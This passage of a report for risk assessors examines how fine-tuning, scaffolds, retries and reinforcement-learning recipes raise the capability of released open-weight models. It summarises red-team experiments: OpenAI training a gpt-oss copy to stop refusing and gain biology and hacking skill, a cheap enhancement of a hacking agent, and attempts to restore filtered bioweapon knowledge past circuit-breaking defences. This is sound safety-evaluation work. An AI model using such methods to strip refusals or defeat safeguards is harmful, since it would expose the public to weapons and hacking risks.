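Since late 2024, developers have trained many models to reason at length before answering, which builds in much of what chain-of-thought prompts used to add. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates the gain from this training. On a set of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's o1 had a gain of about 9 over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. Across several maths and science benchmarks and two families of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of 10. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, though most benchmarks consist of tasks with checkable answers, which suit reasoning models best.

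Part of the gain comes from the extra computation these models use when answering. Epoch AI compared versions of Anthropic's Claude and attributed roughly half the gain to the training and half to longer thinking. *How Well Does RL Scale?* attributes more of the gain to longer thinking, but adds that the training made it useful by letting the model benefit from chains of thought about 30 times as long. The two contributions are therefore hard to separate, and someone who holds the weights of a model without reasoning training can't get the full gain just by having it think longer.

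The training also costs more than most enhancements in the 2023 survey. Epoch AI assumes it added less than 20% to the original compute, but most users couldn't afford even a tenth of a large training budget. If a released model already has this training, its ordinary score includes the benefit. An assessor who then multiplied by 9 for a chain-of-thought prompt would count much the same improvement twice.

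The annual rate of improvement is uncertain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training enhancements make models three times as efficient each year. That compounds to a factor of 9 over two years, compared with 100 at Lifland and colleagues' central rate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also cautions that nearly all the enhancements behind its historical figures date from 2022 and 2023.

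A more direct method is to look at the best scores people have reached. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected results for thousands of models, most of them open-weight, that had gone through further training. For each amount of initial training compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceeded, then checked whether later models exceeded it more often than expected.

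The ceiling barely changed on four of six benchmarks, which covered knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, but it kept rising on difficult maths problems. Models without further training were already close to the ceiling on knowledge tests but well below it in maths and in following instructions. An assessor therefore has much more reason to expect large later gains in those two areas than in knowledge. However, the ceiling describes models built on many different bases, and a particular released model may never reach it. The ceiling also leaves out most of what tools and scaffolds can add, because the tests score the model by itself.

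For scaffolds, *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) reports an experiment close to the one the SaferAI write-up had called for. It kept the model, hardware and time limit fixed and added components one at a time, mainly using the open-weight GLM 5.2. The tasks came from machine-learning competitions, so the results could be compared with those of human entrants.

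By far the largest improvement came from letting the model open files and run code, instead of having it write a complete program for other software to run. No component added after that brought a statistically significant gain. A single agent working for 24 hours earned a medal on 55.7% of a set of 14 tasks. Three copies working in parallel and exchanging messages earned medals on only 33.3%, even though their best entries did nearly as well as the single agent's best. Much of the loss came from choosing the wrong entry to submit.

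Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that training models to work as coding agents has replaced much of what elaborate scaffolds used to provide. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, one elaborate scaffold scored higher on average than the simple agent, although the difference was within the margin of error. Weaker open-weight models may therefore still benefit from scaffolds that stronger ones no longer need.

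## Experiments that try to raise a released model's capability

In 2025, two teams each modified an open-weight model as an attacker might and measured how much more capable it became. OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget, yet their model barely improved at hacking. Wei and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, used less than $36 of computing and raised their model's hacking score by more than 40%. The two results are compatible because the models had been trained differently beforehand, the tasks differed in difficulty, and the teams counted attempts differently.

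### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned private copies of it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* assumes an attacker who has good training software and can collect specialist data, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At about $4.50 per chip-hour, the price implied by the $36 experiment, a seven-figure budget could buy anywhere from about a tenth of that time (for $1 million) to nearly all of it (for $9 million). OpenAI left estimating the cost of the attack to later work.

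The researchers mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. They ran it on OpenAI's internal software for its own reasoning models, and few attackers could match that software. The tests may therefore overestimate what most people could achieve by further training, although the simple scaffolds mentioned earlier lower the estimate.

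To separate willingness from ability, the team also trained one copy solely to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. Other copies were trained in biology or hacking as well, so comparing them with the first copy shows how much the specialist training added.

### Biology

One test requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question, while the fine-tuned copy scored higher than experts, who score about 20%. The zero therefore greatly understated what the weights could do. The researchers attribute most of the improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and to web browsing, which gpt-oss could already do but which they trained it to do further.

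The fine-tuned copy was much weaker at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Early runs had shown that it trailed experts most on this task, so the team added training data aimed at it. The median expert scored 42% on a test built from published procedures, and an expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4% on another built from procedures that are not online. OpenAI reports that every model it tested, including the fine-tuned copy, scored below both marks. The researchers also tried taking the model's most common answer over several attempts at the same question, which did not help.

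They used OpenAI's closed model o3 as a reference point because the company had already judged it below the "High" level. The fine-tuned copy beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and scored lower on the other three internal tests. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the copy did about as well as o3 on average. The model card covers more of SecureBio's work, including agent tasks and manual probing, and ranks the copy below o3 in reliability and depth.

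### Hacking

For hacking, the researchers used *capture-the-flag challenges*, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program or decodes a file to find hidden text. They trained the model on 264 challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. The model's score on that test rose slightly, by less than the margin of error. In the model card, OpenAI reports that the fine-tuned version scored 3 percentage points below o3.

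Removing refusals and adding a browser had helped in biology, but neither helped much with hacking. gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks. Even after training with the browser, it didn't try to use it 74% of the time, and browsing produced something useful only 4% of the time. Most failures came from wasting time on slow commands, making mistakes with tools and giving up on promising approaches too early, and had little to do with security knowledge. The model had already had extensive training as an agent, so the researchers were not surprised that practice on hacking tasks added little.

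*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* also reports results for other methods, such as fine-tuning on another model's successful solutions and having gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next steps. None of them added more than four percentage points.

The researchers also estimated how far retries alone could raise the score. They fitted this curve:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

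Here *p* is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α reflects how much the attempts differ from one another. The attempts are independent when α is 1, and a lower α means that retries repeat earlier failures more often. If *p* is 20% (an invented figure), the chance of at least one success passes 75% after seven attempts when α is 1, but takes about 440 attempts when α is 0.3.

On the professional challenges, the fitted curve reached 75% after 367 attempts, a figure best read as "hundreds". The model card describes 16 runs per challenge. If the curve is based on those runs, it extrapolates to more than 20 times as many attempts as the team made. An attacker searching a private copy of a program for flaws might well make hundreds of attempts, but on a live system that many failures would probably attract attention.

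The hardest tests were five *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which the model has to carry out an entire attack. No model completed any of them without hints. OpenAI's research paper implies that models had some success with hints, but its model card reports none. This may be because the paper covers a near-final version of gpt-oss and the card covers the released one.

A score of zero gives only limited reassurance, because a test that every model fails can't show whether fine-tuning brought one of them closer to passing. OpenAI ran 30 trials for each test, and 30 failures in a row are statistically compatible with a success rate of nearly 10% per trial. The result also applies to the models of August 2025, not the open-weight models available a year later.

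### An enhanced model against unenhanced rivals

OpenAI also wanted to know how much gpt-oss would add to the open-weight models people already had, so it compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. It used special prompts to get around these models' refusals but did not fine-tune them, and in the main biology comparison it did not give them a browser. In effect, OpenAI applied the assumption of post-training enhancement only to gpt-oss.

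Comparing an enhanced gpt-oss with unenhanced rivals tends to exaggerate what the new model adds, as in the earlier example of marginal risk, so OpenAI's conclusion is cautious. On most of the biology tests, at least one unenhanced rival came close even to the enhanced gpt-oss. The researchers also note that most differences in set-up favoured their own model.

But the comparison is a poor guide to how dangerous existing open-weight models were. To partly address this, the researchers tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on R1 with web browsing added. In the SecureBio tests, R1 itself had a browser, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat it by about 3 to 5 points, though OpenAI warns that the software connecting R1 to the browser made this comparison uncertain. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include them.

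### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to comment on its method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR (2025) says that its recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk and be achievable within 14 business days, and that it did not assess the model's overall capability or advise on whether to release it. The reviewers were commenting on an early draft, so the first results METR saw came from a fine-tuned version of o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model.

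METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. One was to report separately how often the model failed because it refused and how often because it lacked the ability. Another was to give the model more practice on laboratory procedures. METR cared about the test of those procedures because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts, so it could decide whether a model counted as "High". METR also asked for further checks on the test, and an earlier version turned out to have overestimated performance. OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models.

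Sources differ on how many recommendations OpenAI adopted. METR writes that OpenAI claimed to have adopted 9 of the 17, but the table in METR's review adds up to 8. In the model card, OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from all three reviewers and says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had labelled urgent. One suggestion it turned down was to let the model choose among several attempts in every test. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little benefit from repeating the others this way.

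Two gaps in the review matter more than the dispute over the count. METR had asked for clear criteria for the "High" level. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally before testing, but it would not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders therefore can't check how close the scores they see came to those thresholds.

The other gap concerns attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. That case was outside the scope, but it is one way costly enhancements can reach ordinary users.

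A confidentiality agreement also required METR to get OpenAI's approval for the review. METR says it didn't change its conclusions, but it removed a reference to an earlier draft of the paper at OpenAI's request.

### Five changes to a hacking agent

Wei and colleagues placed Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight coding model from Alibaba, in an existing scaffold that let it run commands and see the responses for up to 20 rounds per attempt. Their main test was 36 challenges from picoCTF, a hacking contest for high-school students, and they set aside another 54 for practice.

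The imagined attacker had very little money and no outside help. The model could learn from its own attempts and from a checker that confirmed when it had found the hidden text. It had no expert data, web browser or stronger model to learn from. Real attackers can use all three, so the experiment gives a lower bound on what a determined group might achieve with this model.

The team tried five changes:

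- *Retries.* The agent starts again from the beginning after a failure.
- *Longer attempts.* The agent gets more rounds before it has to stop.
- *Prompt revision.* After each failure, the model writes advice for its next attempt.
- *Self-training.* The team fine-tunes the model on its own successful solutions to the practice tasks.
- *Workflow revision.* The model rewrites the procedure that its scaffold follows, and the team keeps the version that does best on the practice tasks.

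The unmodified agent solved an average of 58% of the tasks on a single attempt. Prompt revision was the best of the five changes. With a budget of eight hours on one H100 chip, or under $36, it raised the average to at least 81%, a relative improvement of more than 40%.

### How retries raise the score

Both teams measured success with pass@k. If an agent has the same chance *p* of solving every task and its attempts are independent, the formula given earlier reduces to

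pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With *p* at 0.58, the chance of failing twice is 0.42 × 0.42, or about 0.18. Two attempts would therefore raise the score from 0.58 to 0.82, an apparent gain of 40% with no change to the model, prompt or scaffold.

Real tasks vary in difficulty, so retries help less than the simple formula predicts. Wei and colleagues' agent failed an average of 15.08 of the 36 tasks with one attempt (a score of 0.58), 11.51 with two (0.68) and 6.99 with ten (0.81). The second attempt raised the score by 0.10, instead of the predicted 0.24.

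The reason is that a retry can only help on a task that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails. If it always solved 58% of the tasks and never solved the rest, retries would add nothing. There is an exact relationship for two attempts:

average chance of failing twice = (average chance of failing once)² + variance between tasks

The variance measures how much the chance of failure differs from task to task. Here the left side is about 0.32 and the squared term about 0.18, which leaves a variance of about 0.14. The maximum would be 0.24, for an agent that always or never solves each task. This agent's variance was more than half the maximum, so many tasks were close to certain successes or certain failures.

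Even so, ten plain attempts raised the score to 0.81, about 39% above the single-attempt score. That is nearly all of the headline gain, and it would cost roughly $11 at the paper's prices. Prompt revision did somewhat better than plain retries at intermediate numbers of attempts. After five attempts, the agent failed 8.0 tasks with revised prompts and 8.9 without, but after ten the gap was 0.3 of a task. Revised attempts also used more compute. Eight chip-hours allowed up to 33 plain attempts at the test set but at most 15 revised ones, so the advantage of revision is smaller per dollar than per attempt, and it may disappear with a very small budget.

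### Resettable and one-chance settings

Wei and colleagues distinguish between settings an attacker can reset and settings that allow only one chance. Two of the five changes, retries and prompt revision, cannot be used with one chance, because *k* is 1 and prompt revision relies on earlier failures at the same task. The other three still work, since they either prepare the agent beforehand or lengthen the single attempt. Preparation requires something to practise on, which may mean scouting the target and building a replica.

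The table converts the paper's counts of failed tasks into tasks solved out of 36. The starting figures differ slightly because they come from different sets of runs. The costs are calculated from the paper's figures for computing time.

| Change | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Cost in chip-hours | Works with one chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten plain attempts | 20.9 | 29.0 | about 2.4 | No |
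| Ten attempts with prompt revision | 19.8 | 29.3 | about 5.3 | No |
| 30 rounds instead of 20 | 19.8 | 20.9 | under 2.5 | Yes |
| Self-training | 19.8 | 19.2 | 7.1 | Yes |
| Two workflow revisions | 19.8 | 22.8 | about 5.5 | Yes |

In a resettable setting, the agent completed eight or nine more tasks. When it had only one chance, the best change in the table added three tasks, an improvement of about 15%, and seven further workflow revisions added none. The 40% figure comes from the resettable setting, so it does not apply to an attack on a live, monitored system.

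Longer attempts were inexpensive but soon stopped helping. When the agent had only one attempt, the gain levelled off at 40 rounds, partly because the agent tended to get stuck. In one attempt with a limit of 60 rounds, it began repeating itself in the fifth round and continued until it reached the limit.

For self-training, the team fine-tuned the model on just 33 successful solutions, going through them either 5 or 10 times. The version with 10 passes did better than the original on a single attempt at the practice tasks, but fell behind over many attempts because its solutions had become too similar. Failures in which the agent kept issuing the same command rose from 0.9 to 1.8 of the 36 test tasks.

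An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model solves each of two tasks half the time. It scores 50% with one attempt and 75% with two. After self-training, it always solves one task but solves the other only 20% of the time. Its score rises to 60% with one attempt but falls to 68% with two. Self-training and retries each raise the original score, but combining them gives a lower score than retries alone.

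The evidence that self-training helped is mixed. Wei and colleagues report that the version with 5 passes beat the original on the test tasks at every number of attempts. But in their separate count of failures, it failed slightly more tasks than the original, 16.8 against 16.2. On a test of 36 tasks, such differences could easily be noise.

### Why the two results differ

The experiments differ most in how many attempts the starting score includes. OpenAI reports pass@12 on its capture-the-flag challenges, estimated from 16 runs, both before and after fine-tuning, so its starting score already includes most of the benefit of a few retries. The other experiment's starting score of 0.58 comes from single attempts, so the benefit of retries counts as a gain. With ten attempts, its starting score would have been 0.81, leaving only seven unsolved tasks on which the other changes could improve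 the score.

So an assessor can't raise gpt-oss's pass@12 score by 40% based on the Qwen experiment, because that would count the retries twice.

The Qwen agent's tasks were also much easier. OpenAI no longer reports results on high-school challenges because they are too easy to be very informative about risk, and it used them to train gpt-oss. Wei and colleagues also tried two harder collections. In single attempts, their agent failed an average of 37.4 of 40 tasks in one and 193.5 of 200 in the other. Allowing 30 rounds instead of 20 left both figures almost unchanged. Retries improved the scores, but from a very low base. The gain of over 40% came on the easiest of the three collections, where the agent could already solve more than half the tasks and came close on many others.

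The models also differed in the training they had before the experiment began. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss went through reinforcement learning similar to o3's, which taught it to reason at length, browse the web, run code and call other software. Qwen2.5-Coder, an earlier model, had no comparable training as an agent, and in about 3 of its 16 failed tasks it wrote its output in a format the scaffold couldn't read. Workflow revision eliminated these errors, and ten rounds of prompt revision nearly eliminated them. A model that has already been trained to avoid most such errors has less to gain from the same revisions.

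This explanation is plausible but unproven, because neither team tested the other's model. gpt-oss also made some mistakes when using its tools, and OpenAI's extra training did not make it much better at the professional challenges. A different training set might have helped more. The 264 challenges covered cryptography well but included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Later post-training of the open-weight GLM models is a separate test of how much further training can improve a released model.

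## Experiments on moving an enhancement to another model

OpenAI and Wei et al. each enhanced only one model, so their experiments can't show whether either method would work on another. Other researchers have applied the same enhancement to several models, and giving a model information or the ability to run code tends to help regardless of the model. Training recipes transfer less well, because some only strengthen behaviors that one family of models has and another lacks.

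### Training recipes

Developers often use reinforcement learning to improve a model's mathematics, with a program that checks its final answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, under five different rules for rewarding an answer and kept everything else the same. They measured the model's improvement under each rule on MATH-500, a standard maths benchmark.

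| The training rewards an answer if | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| it is correct | 29.1 |
| it matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| it matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it appears in the required format, right or wrong | 13.8 |

A coin toss carries no information about mathematics, yet it produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from correct answers.

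Shao and colleagues then repeated the training on eight more models. The general-purpose Qwen models improved under every rule except, in some cases, the coin toss. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved significantly only with rewards for correct answers. Meta's Llama models gained little from rewards based on coin tosses or wrong answers, and some got worse.

The team also tested two methods published by other researchers. One trains a model on its own majority answers to the test questions, and the other trains it on a single problem. Both improved Qwen models as much as training on correct answers did, but they often produced no gain in the other model families. An assessor who had credited Llama with the published gains would have overestimated its capability.

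The explanation may lie in a habit that Qwen2.5-Math had before this training. It often writes its reasoning as a Python program, although it has no way to run the program. It did so in 65% of its answers, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training on coin tosses or wrong answers raised the share of code-style answers to about 90% or more. If each style had kept its original accuracy, that shift would have changed the overall score as follows:

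before: 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4%

after: 0.90 × 60.9 + 0.10 × 28.0 = 57.6%

The difference is about 8 points, so the change of style alone accounts for little more than a third of the 21.4 points.

In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues explain how random rewards could strengthen a model's habits. The training method limits how far one update can change the probability of a step. Suppose the limit is 20%. A step with a probability of 90% can't become 20% more likely, because that would take it above 100%, so the limit never blocks an increase, but it does block some decreases. Random pushes in both directions therefore make common steps slightly more common. This improves a model whose strongest habits happen to be useful, but does little for other models.

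Other researchers dispute the size of the gains and their cause. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that weak starting scores inflate many reported gains from reinforcement learning, including these. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper, makes a rough correction that leaves gains of about 15 points from rewarding correct answers and 5 from assigning rewards by coin toss.

Qwen's training data may also have included the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On AIME 2025, a contest whose questions are newer than the models' training data, rewards based on something other than correct answers changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. But the review also cites gains from spurious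 rewards on models outside the Qwen family and describes the cause as an open question.

These explanations matter less to an assessor than to the researchers. If Qwen had memorised the answers, much of the gain wasn't a new capability. If the training strengthened an existing habit, a suitable prompt could have produced much of the same gain, as Shao and colleagues found when they asked the model to reason in code. Neither explanation is a reason to expect the same gain from Llama.

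Even two versions of one model can respond differently to the same training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compared a version of OLMo 2 from the end of its main training, after 3,896 billion tokens, with one from 5 billion tokens later. The two versions had different outcomes when trained on identical answers with identical random rewards.

### Preparing a model to benefit

A failed transfer isn't always final. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models began with similarly low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

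Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already tended to check its results and abandon approaches that weren't working, while Llama rarely did either. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in successful attempts, so there was little to strengthen in Llama. The researchers therefore used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write solutions that showed these behaviours, and fine-tuned Llama on them. The same reinforcement learning then brought Llama to Qwen's level or above.

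Solutions with wrong final answers worked as well as correct ones. Filler text of the same length did not help and left Llama at about 30 to 35%. The behaviour therefore mattered more than the length or the right answer. In this and other cases, training on a stronger model's outputs has recovered part of a capability gap.

A tester who runs a published recipe once, sees no improvement and stops may therefore underestimate what an attacker could do with one more inexpensive step. The experiment used small models and one game, though, and the examples from Claude were specific to that game. To get a more general effect, Gandhi and colleagues further trained Llama on mathematical text selected for the same behaviours, which also let it match Qwen's improvement.

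Earlier training can also leave a model with less to gain from an enhancement. Shao and colleagues found that models that had already been through reinforcement learning improved very little under nearly all the reward rules they tested. OpenAI similarly found little improvement when it gave gpt-oss extra training in hacking.

### Writing a scaffold and using one

An early experiment suggested that scaffolds could require a strong model, even though they don't change the weights and so might seem easier to move. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) wrote a short program that prompts a model for better versions of some code and returns the best one. They then gave the program its own code to improve.

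With GPT-4, the rewritten program did better on a test puzzle after one to three rounds. With GPT-3.5 and the open-weight Mixtral, average performance fell. Only 3 of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 (12%) improved the score by at least 3%. GPT-3.5 had started slightly ahead of GPT-4, at 65% against 61%, so the starting score did not predict which model would improve.

But each model had to *write* its own scaffold. Zelikman and colleagues tested a scaffold written with GPT-4 on five new tasks, and it beat the original program on all five. They did not test it with a weaker model, so GPT-3.5 might have been able to use a scaffold that it could not write.

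A later experiment supports this possibility. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) had stronger models write scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini. All 72 runs beat the small model's unaided score, by an average of 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scaffolds helped most on problems with a procedure that the stronger model could spell out, and less on the hardest reasoning problems. So a weak model may benefit from someone else's scaffold, such as one a user downloads, even if it can't improve its own.

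### How much the choice of scaffold matters

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, compared agents by running nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. On a benchmark of tasks on live websites, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold, and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. How the two companies' models rank on that benchmark therefore depends partly on the choice of scaffold.

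Some scaffolds helped more consistently. On a coding benchmark, a scaffold built for coding beat a general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons using the same model. On a benchmark where agents try to reproduce published research, the specialised scaffold won 9 of 12. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of these 24 comparisons, so a user with a tight budget might still prefer it.

More thinking time was less reliable. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting left the score unchanged or lowered it.

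Moving a scaffold also takes engineering work. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents often contain code that works only with particular models, and that one library for connecting agents to models at first lacked support for GPT-5's reasoning. A scaffold can fail without an error message, so a tester may mistake a software fault for a model's lack of ability. On three benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed.

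Errors can raise scores too. Kapoor and colleagues discovered only after paying for the runs that one scaffold for a customer-service benchmark included real test questions among its examples. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes a legitimate correction to a benchmark's grading that moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. A difference between two published scores may therefore come from the grading software rather than the model or scaffold.

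### One scaffold, several models

The most direct test is to tune a scaffold on one model and run it unchanged on another. *Harness^2* (2026), *MemoHarness* (2026), *AutoSaddler* (2026) and *HarnessCompass* (2026) report such tests. The table shows how much better the new model performed with each tuned scaffold than with the simpler one it had before.

| Scaffold | Tuned on | Moved to | Gain in percentage points |
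|---|---|---|---|
| *Harness^2*, coding tasks | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GLM-5 | 17.3 |
| | | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.6 |
| | | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3 |
| *MemoHarness* | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | 23.3 |
| | | GPT-4.1 | 3.8 |
| *AutoSaddler* | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.6 |
| *HarnessCompass* | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8 |

Every transfer produced a gain, but the gains range from almost nothing to more than 20 points. The open-weight GLM-5 gained the most in both tests that included it. A scaffold tuned on Gemini 3.5 Flash barely improved Gemini 3.7 Flash, so a large gain is not guaranteed even between models in the same family.

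The gain on the original model is also a poor predictor of the gain on another. The MemoHarness scaffold added 8.4 points to GPT-5.3-Codex's score, less than half of what it added to GLM-5's and more than twice what it added to GPT-4.1's. An assessor who assumes that a new model will gain as much as the original may therefore overestimate or underestimate the gain. But the MemoHarness evaluation apparently used only 18 tasks, so each task was worth more than 5 points.

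These teams tested scaffolds they had developed themselves, which may favour positive results. The AutoSaddler team also moved scaffolds produced by two rival methods to Claude Haiku 4.5, where they raised the score from 30.0% to only 30.2% and 31.4%. In *VERSE* (2026), ten scaffolds tuned on a small model gave an average gain close to zero on new models.

The VERSE team compared the records of individual runs to find out why a few scaffolds still helped. Corrections for mistakes that many models make, such as misplaced quotation marks in terminal commands, carried over to other models, but corrections for one model's peculiarities did not. In the earlier example of the library's catalogue, a scaffold that returns clear error messages should help most coding models, but a reminder that stops one model from repeating a bad command may be useless to another.

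Comparisons of existing scaffolds also give mixed results. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports tests of seven models with three scaffolds, in which no scaffold led consistently. On the larger set of tasks, eight of twelve differences between scaffolds on the same model were within 5 points. One pairing elsewhere in the study differed by 14 points, so some effects are large, but averaging over models hides them.

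It isn't clear whether weaker models gain more from scaffolds than stronger ones. *Beyond the Model* (2026) finds that elaborate scaffolds generally help less as models get better at repairing software, but that some models may be too weak to use a complex scaffold at all. If so, models of intermediate strength would gain most. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested five models on questions that require research and tool use, and predicted beforehand that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. On the harder questions, however, Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the test, gained most from the structured scaffolds, and its accuracy varied by up to 28 points between scaffolds.

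Fine-tuning can also make a model dependent on a particular scaffold. *CoTrace* (2026) trained models to work in a terminal while revising the scaffold alongside them. One fine-tuned model solved 24.7% of a set of software repair tasks with a simple outside scaffold and 35.0% with the scaffold developed for it. It stopped without submitting a repair on 155 tasks with the outside scaffold and on 64 with its own. Someone who downloads the improved weights without the matching scaffold may therefore lose much of the benefit.

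Trying several scaffolds can help more than finding the best single one. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), for each task in a research-reproduction benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded with at least one scaffold, and so did GPT-5.4. To reach 100%, a user would have to know which scaffold to choose for each task, or try them in turn and recognise a correct result.

### Knowledge missing from the weights

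Better prompts and scaffolds can't bring out facts that a model never learned. To create models with such gaps, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained one on the full data. For the others, they removed biology text that could help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. Several large developers, including OpenAI, have said that they also filter their data, but O'Brien and colleagues note that none has given precise details of its method or how well it worked.

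The researchers measured the missing knowledge with multiple-choice questions about relatively harmless facts related to biological threats. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so they removed questions that models could guess from the options. They also made a version that scores each answer without showing the model the alternatives. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The models' performance on unrelated subjects did not fall.

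O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 24,453 documents about the removed subjects. The filtered models substantially resisted this for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas defences added after training usually fail within several hundred steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles weakened the added defences they tested but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

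This is still a modest attack in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and an attacker who can afford that can probably afford several times as much. Good data may be harder to obtain. The collection of documents and questions that the researchers used cost its developers more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material would probably require rarer expertise.

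A filtered model can still use information that a prompt or search tool supplies. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by writing 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asking them with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models performed well when given the abstract.

Circuit breaking, an added defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous subjects, also made the models bad at using the abstracts. But none of the defences, including filtering combined with circuit breaking, withstood fine-tuning and the abstracts together. An assessor who tests each enhancement separately could miss this, because two enhancements that each fail alone may succeed in combination.

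The gain in test score may still exaggerate the marginal risk because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, a person with the same search tool could read the papers without the model. Their questions tested whether a model could find an answer in a short passage, which is much easier than planning laboratory work. They also used small models with no training as assistants or agents, so the results may not hold for a large current model that can search, reason and run code.

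### What a tester must rerun

Testers can most safely assume that basic access to information and tools will transfer to another model. If a model can read instructions and issue commands, giving it relevant documents, a terminal and clear error messages will probably help. Corrections for common tool errors have also transferred well. The size of the gain depends on what the model can already do, so testers should be more confident that these enhancements will help than in any estimate of how much.

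A scaffold tuned to one model needs to be tested again on the target model. The tester should run the target model with both a simple scaffold and the borrowed one, repeat the runs, and read the records for crashes or faulty tool calls. If the borrowed scaffold fails because of a software fault, the tester should repair it before concluding that the model can't use it. The baseline measurement should include a short search for a better prompt, since a weak baseline makes any enhancement look more effective.

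Reinforcement-learning recipes are the least safe enhancements to assume will work on another model without testing, particularly when the evidence comes from a single model family. Testing a recipe means training the target model with it and measuring the result on questions newer than the model's training data. If the recipe fails, it is worth trying again after a small amount of fine-tuning on examples of the required behaviour. The tester should then run the trained model both with and without the intended scaffold and information sources, because testing the training and the tools separately can miss their combined effect.

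If there is no time for these tests, estimating the gain as a range reflects the uncertainty better than reusing the original model's gain. For a tuned scaffold, the results so far justify a range from near zero to above the gain on the model it was built for.

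## Further training of the same released base model

The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article by the Italian technology company noze, quotes Z.ai's launch post: "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3". The base model, meaning the network after its initial training, stayed the same. The difference between the two models' scores therefore shows roughly how much two more months of work added to a model that people could already download.

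Z.ai says the models share a base, and their identical size of 753.3 billion parameters is consistent with that. It is less clear which checkpoint the further training started from. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the process as fine-tuning GLM-5.2. If Z.ai instead started from an earlier, unpublished checkpoint, someone who downloaded GLM-5.2 couldn't have started from the same point.

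### How Z.ai trained GLM-5.3

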